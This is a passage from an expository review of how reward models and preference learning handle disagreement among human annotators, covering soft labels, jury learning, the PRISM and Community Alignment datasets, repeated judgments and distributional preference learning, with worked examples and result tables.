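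Raters differed in 85.3% of cases, though this figure counts "agree" against "strongly agree" as a disagreement. Some of the differences followed social groups. Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, that conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and that Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. The regression tables in the paper's extended version (2025) show that these percentages are differences in odds. If half of women gave a response a certain toxicity rating or higher, about 45% of men would. Whether raters lived in Germany or the United States made no significant difference on any dimension. Seven of the 70 effects in the tables were significant. Chance alone would produce three or four, but several of the seven are too strong to be chance.

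They then fine-tuned seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Most experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. The loss has the same logistic form as before, and a response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model. In each pair, Ali and colleagues treated the response with the better rating as preferred. Each participant saw only five random responses, so most of these pairs probably compare ratings from different people.

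GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the responses for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1. Its scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses. The table shows how much toxicity fell under each way of handling disagreement, compared with the same models before fine-tuning.

| Treatment of disagreement | Toxicity labels | Change in toxicity |
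|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Most frequent rating, ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous responses only | about 250 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting and six times as much as requiring full agreement. Much of the difference from full agreement could come from the amount of data, since requiring it leaves about one response in seven. Averaging also did much better than majority voting, and the number of labels can't explain that, because both give one label per response. If three people rate a response 2, 2 and 5, the majority label is 2 and the average is 3, so the dissenter still influences the average. Averaging's advantage over majority voting is the study's best evidence that minority ratings carry useful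 information. Majority voting was at a disadvantage, though, because with about three raters and a five-point scale, often no two raters agree, and the "majority" is then a random rater's choice. That probably explains why it did hardly better than using one rater.

The other experiments varied the rating scale, the training method and the group whose ratings were used. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for two-point ratings. However, Ali and colleagues made the coarser scales by merging the five-point ratings, and they left neutral ratings out of the two-point version. When they trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) reduced it by 0.020. GRPO generates several answers to a prompt and rewards those that score above their average.

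In these comparisons, a model counts as better if GPT-4o-mini rated it less toxic or more emotionally aware. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants'. These results show that the choice of raters changes the model. Whether the change is an improvement depends on whether one agrees with GPT-4o-mini's ratings, and a judge that rated emotional awareness as the Black or conservative participants did might have ranked the models differently.

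Ali and colleagues preserved disagreement in the training data, but none of their outcomes shows that variation survived training. They measured the toxicity of each model's single most likely answer, and a model could score perfectly on that test while ignoring everyone who had found the original responses acceptable. They describe their subject as how standard training homogenises values, which describes the experiments more fairly than the phrase "preserving disagreement" does.

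### Accuracy against the majority is the wrong test

Two studies of text classifiers, which sort posts into categories, looked more directly at whether a model reproduces the split. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) used HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts that three annotators each had labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed about 950 of the test posts, and for 42.6% of those they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. Carelessness doesn't explain this well, because annotators had also marked the words that justified their labels, and 58% of the pairs who disagreed about such a post had marked words that overlapped by at least half.

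They trained one classifier on majority labels, one on soft labels, and a third that averages separate outputs for each of 106 annotators. All three matched the majority label on about 80% of the unanimous posts and on 58% or less of the others. On posts at the boundary between hateful and offensive, soft labels raised accuracy from 0.595 to 0.605, a difference well within chance, while the per-annotator model scored 0.553. When wrong, the soft-label model had an average confidence of 0.648, compared with 0.710 for the majority-label model and 0.495 for the per-annotator model.

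Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that training can't fix the problem and that annotation has to change, for example to a graded scale of harm. Their accuracy figures don't support so strong a conclusion. Every post at this boundary has a 2–1 split, and accuracy measures only whether the model picks the majority label, not whether it predicts the split, so soft labels can do little to improve it. The confidence figures are more informative, since 0.648 is close to the two-thirds of votes that the majority label received on these posts.

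Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, measured how closely a model's predictions match the split of votes itself. Their main data are 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram, each labeled by five annotators. All five agreed on the severity (mild, moderate or severe) for only 4.1% of the comments. The researchers trained one copy of a classifier on the majority label and an otherwise identical copy on the distribution of labels. The two scored almost the same on a standard accuracy measure, at 0.685 and 0.696.

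They also compared the predicted and actual distributions with the Brier score, which adds up squared errors and is 0 for a perfect match. Here the copies were far apart, at 0.294 and 0.155. But the majority-trained copy could recover most of that difference without retraining:

| Step, each added to or replacing a simpler one | Brier score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Train on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
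| Divide the outputs by one number, fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| Use a richer adjustment, fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Fit a 12-parameter adjustment to the label distributions | 0.144 | 67% |
| Retrain on the distributions, then adjust | 0.137 | 70% |

In the last column, 0.069 counts as the best possible score, because even a model that knew the views of the whole annotator pool could not exactly match a sample of five labels. Half of the gain came from correcting overconfidence, which used no information about disagreement. Retraining added three percentage points after the other steps, and on its own it did worse than the 12-parameter adjustment. On two other datasets, about irony and abuse, simple rescaling again gave most of the gain, and retraining added four or five points.

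This advice doesn't carry over unchanged to reward models, because retraining can change which answer wins, whereas for a classifier it is a small refinement. The simplest adjustment divides every output by one number. Dividing every reward by 2 affects the trained policy exactly as doubling $\beta$ would, making it less extreme but never changing the order of the answers. In the running example, a reward model trained on majority labels ranks A first both before and after any such rescaling. Training on the three vote shares puts B first, because the fit then follows the Borda count.

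Rescaling also can't identify the pairs people disagree on. Bisharat and colleagues tried to detect contested comments from the model's own uncertainty, but scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, and the result stayed at chance level after calibration. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found the same problem in reward models, which still treated contested pairs much like agreed ones after training on every individual label. Soft labels give the model the right target for each pair, but it must still learn to predict from the text which new pairs will be contested, which seems harder.

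### An earlier attempt with simulated votes

Most comparison datasets have one vote per pair, so there is no split to train on. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried to fill the gap with a language model. For each pair in four existing datasets they asked Llama-3 70B for ten judgments, with enough randomness to imitate a group of people, and turned the result into a margin:

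$$m=\frac{\left|k-\tfrac n2\right|}{\tfrac n2},\qquad \ell=-\log\sigma\big(r(y^+)-r(y^-)-m\big)$$

Here $k$ of the $n$ simulated judgments favour one of the answers, and $y^+$ is still the answer the human annotator chose. The margin is 1 when the judgments are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. With the running example's votes, the margin would be 0.1 for A against B and 1 for B against C.

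The margin makes the model separate agreed pairs more than contested ones. At a lead of 2, the pressure to widen it is about 0.27 for B over C and 0.13 for A over B. But the pressure never reverses, so the margin, unlike a soft label, can't correct a lead that is already too wide. The margin also doesn't depend on which side the simulated judges took. If all ten rejected the human's choice, the margin would be 1 and training would push even harder for that choice.

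Padmakumar and colleagues tested the method on 150 pairs, for which three people estimated how many out of ten users would prefer each answer. On the 106 pairs whose prompts allow several good answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. It hardly changed on prompts with one correct answer. The largest gain, from 0.472 to 0.658, was on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries, but that test had only 25 pairs. The correlation fell on two of the training datasets. These pairs had no real vote counts, and Padmakumar and colleagues warn that simulated annotators may misrepresent the people they simulate. They offer the method for cases where collecting more human judgments is too expensive.

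### What a vote count leaves out

Soft labels can't distinguish indifference from conflict. If people split evenly over two paraphrases and over two answers about abortion, the target gap between scores is zero in both cases. Training then doesn't push the policy to handle the two cases differently, although a developer might want it to pick either paraphrase but treat the abortion question with care. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that the Bradley–Terry formula can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores. Methods that predict a range of scores for each answer try to remove this limitation. With three or more answers, a single score per answer can't always reproduce even the vote shares, as the running example showed.

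Within these limits, soft labels are an easy improvement on majority labels wherever a project already has several votes per pair. They need no new model, almost no extra computing and no information about the annotators. A developer can document them by publishing the vote counts. Outsiders can then recompute the majority winner or the Borda order and see how close each decision was.

Collecting the votes is the main expense, since five labels per item cost five times as much as one. Repeated labels may matter less for training than for checking the result. Bisharat and colleagues could fit their 12-parameter adjustment almost as well with one label per comment as with five, because the fit draws on the whole dataset, but they needed all five to measure how well a prediction matched the split. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore collect single votes on many training pairs and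 keep repeated votes for a test set.

Anonymous votes don't show who disagreed, however many are collected. In the irony dataset, which records annotators' gender, Bisharat and colleagues found that men and women called about the same share of items ironic (32% and 30%), yet their majorities differed on 26% of the items. Training on the distribution of votes matched both groups better than an adjusted majority-trained model did, lowering the Brier score from 0.212 to 0.205 for men and from 0.249 to 0.244 for women, but the gap between the groups stayed about the same. The model gives one prediction per item, so it must be wrong about at least one group whenever the two read an item differently. Approaches such as jury learning, which predicts how each annotator would judge an item, can give the groups separate predictions, but only if the dataset records who gave each label.

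## Recording who gave each judgment

If every label has an annotator identifier, even an arbitrary number, anyone with the data can compare choices made by the same person, calculate the vote share within a group, or exclude some people and see whether the winner changes. Researchers first used identifiers this way to moderate online comments, and later included them when collecting judgments of chatbot answers.

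### Juries of predicted annotators

A developer who trains a toxicity classifier on majority labels decides whose idea of toxicity counts. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposed leaving that choice to whoever runs the classifier. In its dataset, 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4. Five people rated each comment, and each person rated at least 20 comments. The annotators also gave their gender, race, age, education and politics, and said whether they were parents and whether religion mattered to them. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two people who rated the same comment disagreed about whether it was toxic 35.9% of the time.

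The model resembles recommender systems that predict how a viewer will rate a film. It combines numerical descriptions of the comment's text, the annotator's groups and the individual annotator, and training adjusts all three to predict each person's rating. The model has to predict ratings of comments that nobody has rated, so it relies on how each person rated similar text, whereas a film recommender can usually draw on other viewers' ratings of the film.

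The operator then assigns characteristics, such as "woman" or "Black conservative", to the seats of a jury, usually twelve. The program draws annotators who fit the seats, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats the draw 100 times, takes the median result as the verdict, and reports how often the juries reached a different result. It can also find the smallest change to the seats that would reverse the verdict. An operator can write rules that change the jury depending on the subject, for instance by adding women when a comment concerns sexual harassment.

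On comments held out of training, the jury model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier, which makes the same prediction for everyone. The classifier's error was larger for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83), whereas the jury model's error was about the same for both (0.65 and 0.62).

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the juries. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool of annotators. On average, the juries reversed the standard classifier's decision on 13.6% of comments. Annotators had disagreed more often about the reversed comments (46.4% of the time) than about the others (37.2%).

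Some of the decisions counted in the 13.6% probably changed because the jury model made better predictions, not because the moderators chose different people. Even for ordinary groups of ten annotators from the dataset, the jury model predicted the average rating with an error of 0.27, against 0.41 for the standard classifier. A comparison with a jury that mirrored the dataset would have isolated the effect of the moderators' choices.

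With jury learning, an operator can state the aggregation rule in one sentence, and an outsider can dispute it. Gordon and colleagues want organisations to publish their juries and let the public try others. They acknowledge that an operator could fill the seats with racists, though publication would at least expose this. The verdict is still a single number, so it loses the variation present in the predictions. But the operator can change the jury without collecting new labels or retraining the model.

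### PRISM: 1,500 people and their own questions

Few public datasets of chatbot answers identified their annotators, but *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) did. The researchers recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork site Prolific. Two samples of about 300 roughly matched the British and American censuses on age, gender and ethnicity, and 33 smaller national studies covered other countries. All participants spoke English, and the group was still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

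Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted a chatbot to behave. They then held about six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something that mattered to them, and two on something controversial in their community. In each conversation, up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as a number from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model continued the conversation and offered two answers at each later turn. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, each linked to the participant's profile.

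People's backgrounds partly predicted what they talked about. After accounting for the type of conversation, 11% of the estimated effects of identity were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. But people from different backgrounds also asked the same things. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants wrote the prompts in one cluster asking whether God exists. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues report that people's preferences still differed within such clusters, so topic cannot explain all the disagreement.

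The ranking of models changed with who was judging and with the subject. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of this variation is probably noise, because the ranking of the top ten models also varied a lot between random samples of 100 people.

Another experiment tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everybody. When 100 White Americans chose, the population as a whole did at least as well on average as when a representative 100 chose, but non-White participants did worse. An average can therefore hide a loss to a minority even when the data record who belongs to it. Even the most popular model in the American sample gave a participant's favourite opening answer only 45% of the time. The other 55% didn't necessarily want a different kind of model, since participants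 wrote their own prompts and a model may have lost because it lacked information about the subject.

Letting participants write their own prompts also limits PRISM. Hardly any two participants judged the same answers, so the dataset records who made each judgment but not what share of people preferred each answer in a pair. The profiles did let researchers find the same people again two years later. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 of them try new models and found that adapting a model to each person's old ratings was little better than training on everyone's ratings together.

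### Community Alignment: answers that differ enough

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports research at Meta that involved two separate groups of people. About 15,000 people answered a survey, and another 3,603 annotators made the comparisons in the released dataset, Community Alignment. Later papers sometimes merge the two groups. For example, *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset as a 15,000-participant study.

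The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples for the survey in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each respondent saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and chose among four answers. One was a Llama model's default answer. The research team prepared the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one balanced them. Most prompts concerned one of two scales from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the second from "survival", meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression.

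In every country, respondents' scores spread widely around the middle of both scales. Nearly all of the 21 language models that answered the same prompts in English scored as secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of the human scores were at or above the models' lowest score on both scales.

The spread in people's scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because each respondent saw only about 14 prompts on these two scales, perhaps seven for each. Even if people had picked at random among the three prepared answers, their scores would have spread around the middle with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' scores are averages over about three times as many prompts, which narrows their spread. Neither effect explains why the models' scores fell to one side of the human average.

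Zhang, Milli and colleagues argue that this uniformity spoils the data that developers collect. If a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", some people would like an answer that draws on their faith and others a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, people's choices among them can't reveal this difference. Similarly, if the candidates in the running example had been three wordings of A, the votes would have been close to random, and nobody would have learned that 45 annotators wanted B.

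When a model wrote four answers independently, they included a traditional one only 15% of the time, averaged over the models, and one with survival values 30% of the time. Asking one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised these shares to 60% and 53%. Zhang, Milli and colleagues call this method negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of answer in the set makes a second of the same kind less likely.

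To test the effect on training, they prepared three sets of candidate answers to PRISM's opening prompts: answers that one Llama model wrote independently, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and contrasting answers that the Llama model wrote together. GPT-4o acted as an annotator, always choosing the answer closer to a given value, such as tradition. Fine-tuning on either of the first two sets barely changed the model, and its answers beat the original model's only about half the time. After fine-tuning on the contrasting answers, the model's answers won roughly 70% to 90% of the time.

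GPT-4o also judged the results, so the experiment does not directly measure human preferences. It is still a convincing test of the candidate answers, because such a consistent annotator should have been easy to learn from. PRISM also provides some human evidence. Participants' ratings were closer together in later turns, where both answers came from the same model, than in the opening turn, where the answers came from different models.

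When a dataset uses contrasting answers, the model that writes them determines which contrasts annotators see. People will probably disagree more about these answers than about those a chatbot normally gives, so the dataset's vote shares are a poor estimate of how often ordinary answers divide users.

Community Alignment's annotators chose among three contrasting answers and one default answer at the start of each conversation, then continued it with their own messages. They came from the same five countries as the survey respondents. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The table compares the dataset with the two others.

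| | Jury learning data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 17,280 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Judgments | about 538,000 ratings | 68,371 ratings | 233,319 comparisons |
| Judgments per person | at least 20 ratings | median of 19 comparisons | median of 67 comparisons |
| People per item | 5 | usually 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

The prompts with ten or more annotators are the most useful part of Community Alignment for studying disagreement. They include both the vote share and who was on each side, so outsiders can apply the Borda count, the Copeland rule or a jury to the same judgments and compare the winners.

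### Why a second judgment helps

If each person makes a second comparison, researchers can, under mild conditions, distinguish a crowd of indifferent people from two opposed camps, which they cannot do from vote shares alone. Halpern and colleagues attribute this result to two 2026 papers, by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis and by Ge and colleagues. Both groups assume that how much a person likes an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features. Chidambaram and colleagues allow for Bradley–Terry noise in people's choices, while Ge and colleagues assume people always pick the answer they like more.

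The second judgment can also be the first question again. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove what this adds. Let $Y$ be $+1$ when a person chooses A over B and $-1$ when the person chooses B. Write $m(z)$ for the average answer that person $z$ would give if the question came up many times. Lasting disagreement, $\tau$, is the variance of $m$ across people. If $Y^{(1)}$ and $Y^{(2)}$ are two answers from the same person, then

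$$\tau=\mathrm{Var}\big(m(Z)\big)=\mathbb{E}\big[Y^{(1)}Y^{(2)}\big]-\big(\mathbb{E}[Y]\big)^2$$

This holds because a person's two answers are independent draws with the same average, so their product averages $m(z)^2$. The formula means that $\tau/2$ is the rate at which two different people disagree minus the rate at which one person contradicts their own earlier choice.

The next table applies this to three populations that each prefer A to B by 55 to 45. In the first, everyone picks A 55% of the time. In the second, people form the two firm blocs from the running example. In the third, 10 people firmly want A and the other 90 have no preference and toss a coin.

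| Population | Two people disagree | A person contradicts an earlier choice | Lasting disagreement $\tau$ | People with no preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly to A | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0 | 0% |
| Two firm blocs | 49.5% | 0% | 0.99 | 0% |
| Ten firm, 90 tossing a coin | 49.5% | 45% | 0.09 | 90% |

Single anonymous votes look the same in all three populations. Repeated questions separate them, but can't always distinguish a weak preference from none. If everybody usually had no preference and occasionally wanted A, their repeated answers would look the same as the first population's. An option to answer "no preference" distinguishes the two cases. Saravanan and colleagues show that combining repeated questions with this option recovers the average preference, the lasting disagreement and the share of missing preferences.

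The paper's general bound requires about 880 repeated judgments and 3,500 single ones to estimate $\tau$ for a single pair of answers to within 0.2 with 95% confidence. The bound is conservative, and by the usual normal approximation about 100 repeats would be enough if the vote share is already well known. Few developers would collect even that many for every prompt, but they could do it for a whole category, such as political questions. They would have to space the repeats out, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent.

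A developer can ask each person two different questions without collecting more labels, by asking 100 people twice instead of 200 people once, but this samples fewer people. Halpern and colleagues mention that having annotators pick the best of three answers instead of two also reveals the mix of preferences under suitable conditions.

Response times can replace some of this information, even when annotators are anonymous. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, assume that people gather evidence for each answer until it passes a threshold, so stronger preferences lead to faster choices. If everybody has the same threshold, choices and times together reveal the population's average preference. But some people are more careful than others, so their thresholds differ, and an average still doesn't show who disagrees.

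### Do the labels express preferences at all?

The case for preserving disagreement depends on annotators having real preferences, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that they often have none. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave largely unrelated answers. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion, which researchers call a non-attitude. Later studies found that people also form preferences on the spot, depending on the wording of a question or the order of the options. Annotators may also understand the same question differently, taking "helpful" to mean informative, comforting or practical.

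Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where a participant had rated nearly the same exchange twice. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases, or 20%. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, model and answer were identical, and the scores differed by an average of 35 points. One participant gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100.

These cases are a poor guide to opinions on serious questions such as abortion, on which participants may have firm views. PRISM's designers didn't plan any repeats, and an identical exchange is most likely when someone types something as short as "Hello". Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases had no preference behind them, mainly because the content gave people so little to judge.

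Their second dataset, PluriHarms, is more relevant. Its 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words. An annotator's two ratings of a pair were within 15 points 71% of the time, but differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

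The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pushes the results in one direction instead of averaging out. The scale could explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, though, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A developer who filters out inconsistent annotators might remove people with more permissive views along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

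Developers can best answer this objection by measuring how much of the disagreement lasts. If people contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, $\tau$ is close to zero and there is little to preserve. If they contradict themselves much less, the disagreement is more than noise. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend small sets of repeated items, and accept that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes easier than judging an abstract quality. Their figures come from numerical ratings, and a person can waver between rating an answer 50 and 80 while being sure that it is better than another.

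However, repeats can't reveal a misunderstanding that an annotator applies consistently. If someone always takes "helpful" to mean comforting, $\tau$ will include that misunderstanding as lasting disagreement. Written reasons could expose it, and in Community Alignment the annotators gave reasons for 44% of their comparisons.

A forced choice can also make people look more divided than they are. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers to 107 prompts as acceptable or not. Each prompt had three answers, and three people judged them. On 79% of the prompts, two or more answers were acceptable to at least two of the three people. The paper opens with the example of Malaysia's independence date, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

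The 79% figure shows that people are tolerant, but not that their acceptances follow distinct cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each acceptance had been independent, with that probability, two or more answers would still have won a majority on about 80% of prompts. Evidence of such viewpoints has to come from the reasons participants wrote, some of which do appeal to local or cultural considerations.

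Tolerance still matters for the running example. If the 45 people who rank A last still find it acceptable, the 55–45 split is a choice between two acceptable answers, and a developer could safely use either. If they find A unacceptable while everyone can accept B, the case for B is much stronger. Comparisons alone don't show which is true. Adding a "no preference" option wouldn't show it either, because people might choose it when both answers are good or when both are bad. Asking people whether each answer is acceptable would distinguish these cases.

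### What identifiers cost

Recording an identifier costs almost nothing. Most of the expense is in recruiting a broad group of people and paying them properly. PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or about £15,750 for all 1,500 participants, before fees and the cost of running the models. Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education, and each of its annotators did far more work.

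Even so, there is little data on any one person. Suppose a PRISM participant prefers the blunter answer in 13 of 19 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for that person's rate of preferring bluntness runs from about 46% to 85%, which includes 50%, so the choices could be random. With 67 comparisons, the median in Community Alignment, and 46 blunt choices, the interval runs from 57% to 78%. Both intervals assume that every comparison offers a blunt and a gentle answer, but few do. A model can use information from similar people, as jury learning does, but it may then miss what is unusual about someone. On both datasets, Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy from giving each person a separate reward.

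Privacy problems are harder to solve with money. A PRISM profile combines age, religion, ethnicity and country with conversations about topics such as abortion. The research team used pseudonyms, checked for personal details and forbade data users to identify anyone, but acknowledged that risks remain. The national studies outside Britain and the United States had fewer than 30 participants on average, so a few facts could identify someone. Gordon and colleagues warn that attackers could match annotators' records with other data. They suggest that future projects tell annotators about this risk and explore differential privacy, which adds noise to hide individuals.

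Identifying each annotator by a random number avoids much of the danger. That is enough to calculate $\tau$, count how many people prefer A to both B and C, or check whether five people supplied half the data. Only questions about groups require a profile, and a developer could keep the profiles private while publishing the random numbers. Outsiders would then have to trust the developer's account of which groups took part.

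Profiles also predict people's views less well than they appear to. Suppose the 100 annotators are 50 women and 50 men, and 30 of the women and 25 of the men prefer A. A jury of only women would tend to choose A, although 20 of the 50 women prefer B. Guessing each person's choice from their gender would be right 55 times out of 100, no better than guessing A for everyone.

Gordon and colleagues measured this gap on their toxicity data. Giving their model annotators' groups but not their identities reduced its average error from 0.90 to 0.81. Adding the identities reduced it to 0.61, so group membership accounted for less than a third of the total improvement. Some of the rest may come from rating habits, since a person who rates everything a point higher than others is easy to predict. Having annotators compare comments instead of rating them would cancel out such a habit. But an operator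 who fills a jury by race, gender and politics still knows only a little about how its members will vote, and so does an outsider who reads the published list of seats.

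## Predicting a range of scores for each answer

Many comparison datasets don't record who made each judgment. A reward model trained on them can still predict a range of scores for each answer, wide where judgments conflict and narrow where they agree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proposed and named this method in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

### Hidden context

They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator was following, or a passing lapse of judgment.

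To show the harm this can do, they imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, aid for low-income students. The comparisons don't record which users are poor, so the reward model gives information about the grants a low score, even though it helps poor students far more than it bothers the others. Ordinary training combines such judgments by the Borda rule into a score that doesn't show that anyone disagreed.

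Distributional preference learning comes in two versions. In the mean-and-variance version, the reward model predicts a mean $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(y)$ for each answer $y$. The formula for a comparison assumes that each answer's score is a random draw from a normal distribution and that the higher draw wins:

$$P(y\succ y')=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{\sigma(y)^2+\sigma(y')^2}}\right)$$

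Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.3, the answer with the higher mean wins 99% of the time. If both standard deviations are 3, it wins 59% of the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each annotator's choice, so it can account for a split vote by widening the ranges as well as by moving the means closer together.

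The categorical version predicts a probability $p_i(y)$ for each of ten evenly spaced score levels from 0 to 1. An answer wins if its level is higher, and ties count as half a win:

$$P(y\succ y')=\sum_{i>j}p_i(y)\,p_j(y')+\tfrac12\sum_i p_i(y)\,p_i(y')$$

This version can put probability at both ends of the scale and none in the middle, which a normal distribution can't do. Both versions train on ordinary comparisons and add almost no computation, since the network's last layer has two or ten outputs instead of one.

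### The mean and the low end

The utilities in the running example show what a range could add.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the 55 annotators | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Value to the 45 annotators | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.225 |
| Variance | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10th percentile | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Ranking the answers by their mean scores puts B first, A second and C third. A cautious rule that ranks them by their 10th percentiles also puts B first, but it ties A with C, because each is worth nothing to a large group. The two rules can also choose different winners. If B were worth only 0.1 to the 55 people who rank it second, A would have the highest mean, but the cautious rule would still choose B, since B's 10th percentile would be 0.1 and A's is 0.

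However, comparisons alone don't recover these ranges. Both formulas draw the two answers' scores independently, but the scores are linked, because the people who value A least value B most. With the true ranges, independent draws would make A beat B 43% of the time instead of 55%, and B beat C 88% of the time instead of 100%. Training on the vote shares therefore moves the model away from the true ranges.

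A ten-level model can match all three vote shares exactly. It puts 55% of A's probability on the top level and 45% on the bottom, all of B's on one level in between, and all of C's on a level below B's. If C is at 0.11, B can be at 0.22 or 0.89 without changing any prediction. A has the higher mean in the first case and B in the second. Predicting a range therefore doesn't overcome the limit on learning averages from pooled votes.

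The mean-and-variance version can match the vote shares as closely as one likes by giving A a wide range and B and C very narrow ones. Its formula gives A more than half the votes against B only if A's mean is higher, so A has the highest mean in this fit. Both versions would correctly identify A as divisive but would treat B as undisputed, even though B is one group's favourite and the other's second choice.

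Recording annotators' identities would not solve a further problem with a cautious rule. Comparisons depend only on the gaps between a person's scores, so adding 1 to all the scores of the 45 people would not change any of their choices. A would then be worth 1 to everybody, while B would be worth 0.5 to some and 2 to others, and the cautious rule would choose A, although B's mean would still be 0.175 higher. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, under weak conditions, only a weighted average of people's scores, possibly plus a constant, gives a ranking that doesn't depend on such shifts. A developer who wants to use the low end of the range therefore needs ratings on a common scale, or a convention such as setting everyone's last choice to 0.

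### A test on unsafe answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on hidden context they had created themselves. They took Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The prompts in the two parts differed, so a reward model could use them to predict which criterion applied. To prevent this, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then trained reward models, starting from Llama-2-7B, without including which criterion each label was based on.

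The test used 187 pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe answer and one unsafe answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the unsafe answer higher, and how often it agreed with annotators about which answer to a harmless prompt was more helpful. The cautious rule scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its range.

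| Training data and scoring | Unsafe answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels, one score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels, one score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Mixed labels, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mixed labels, mean and variance, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mixed labels, mean and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Mixed labels, ten levels, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
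| Mixed labels, ten levels, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

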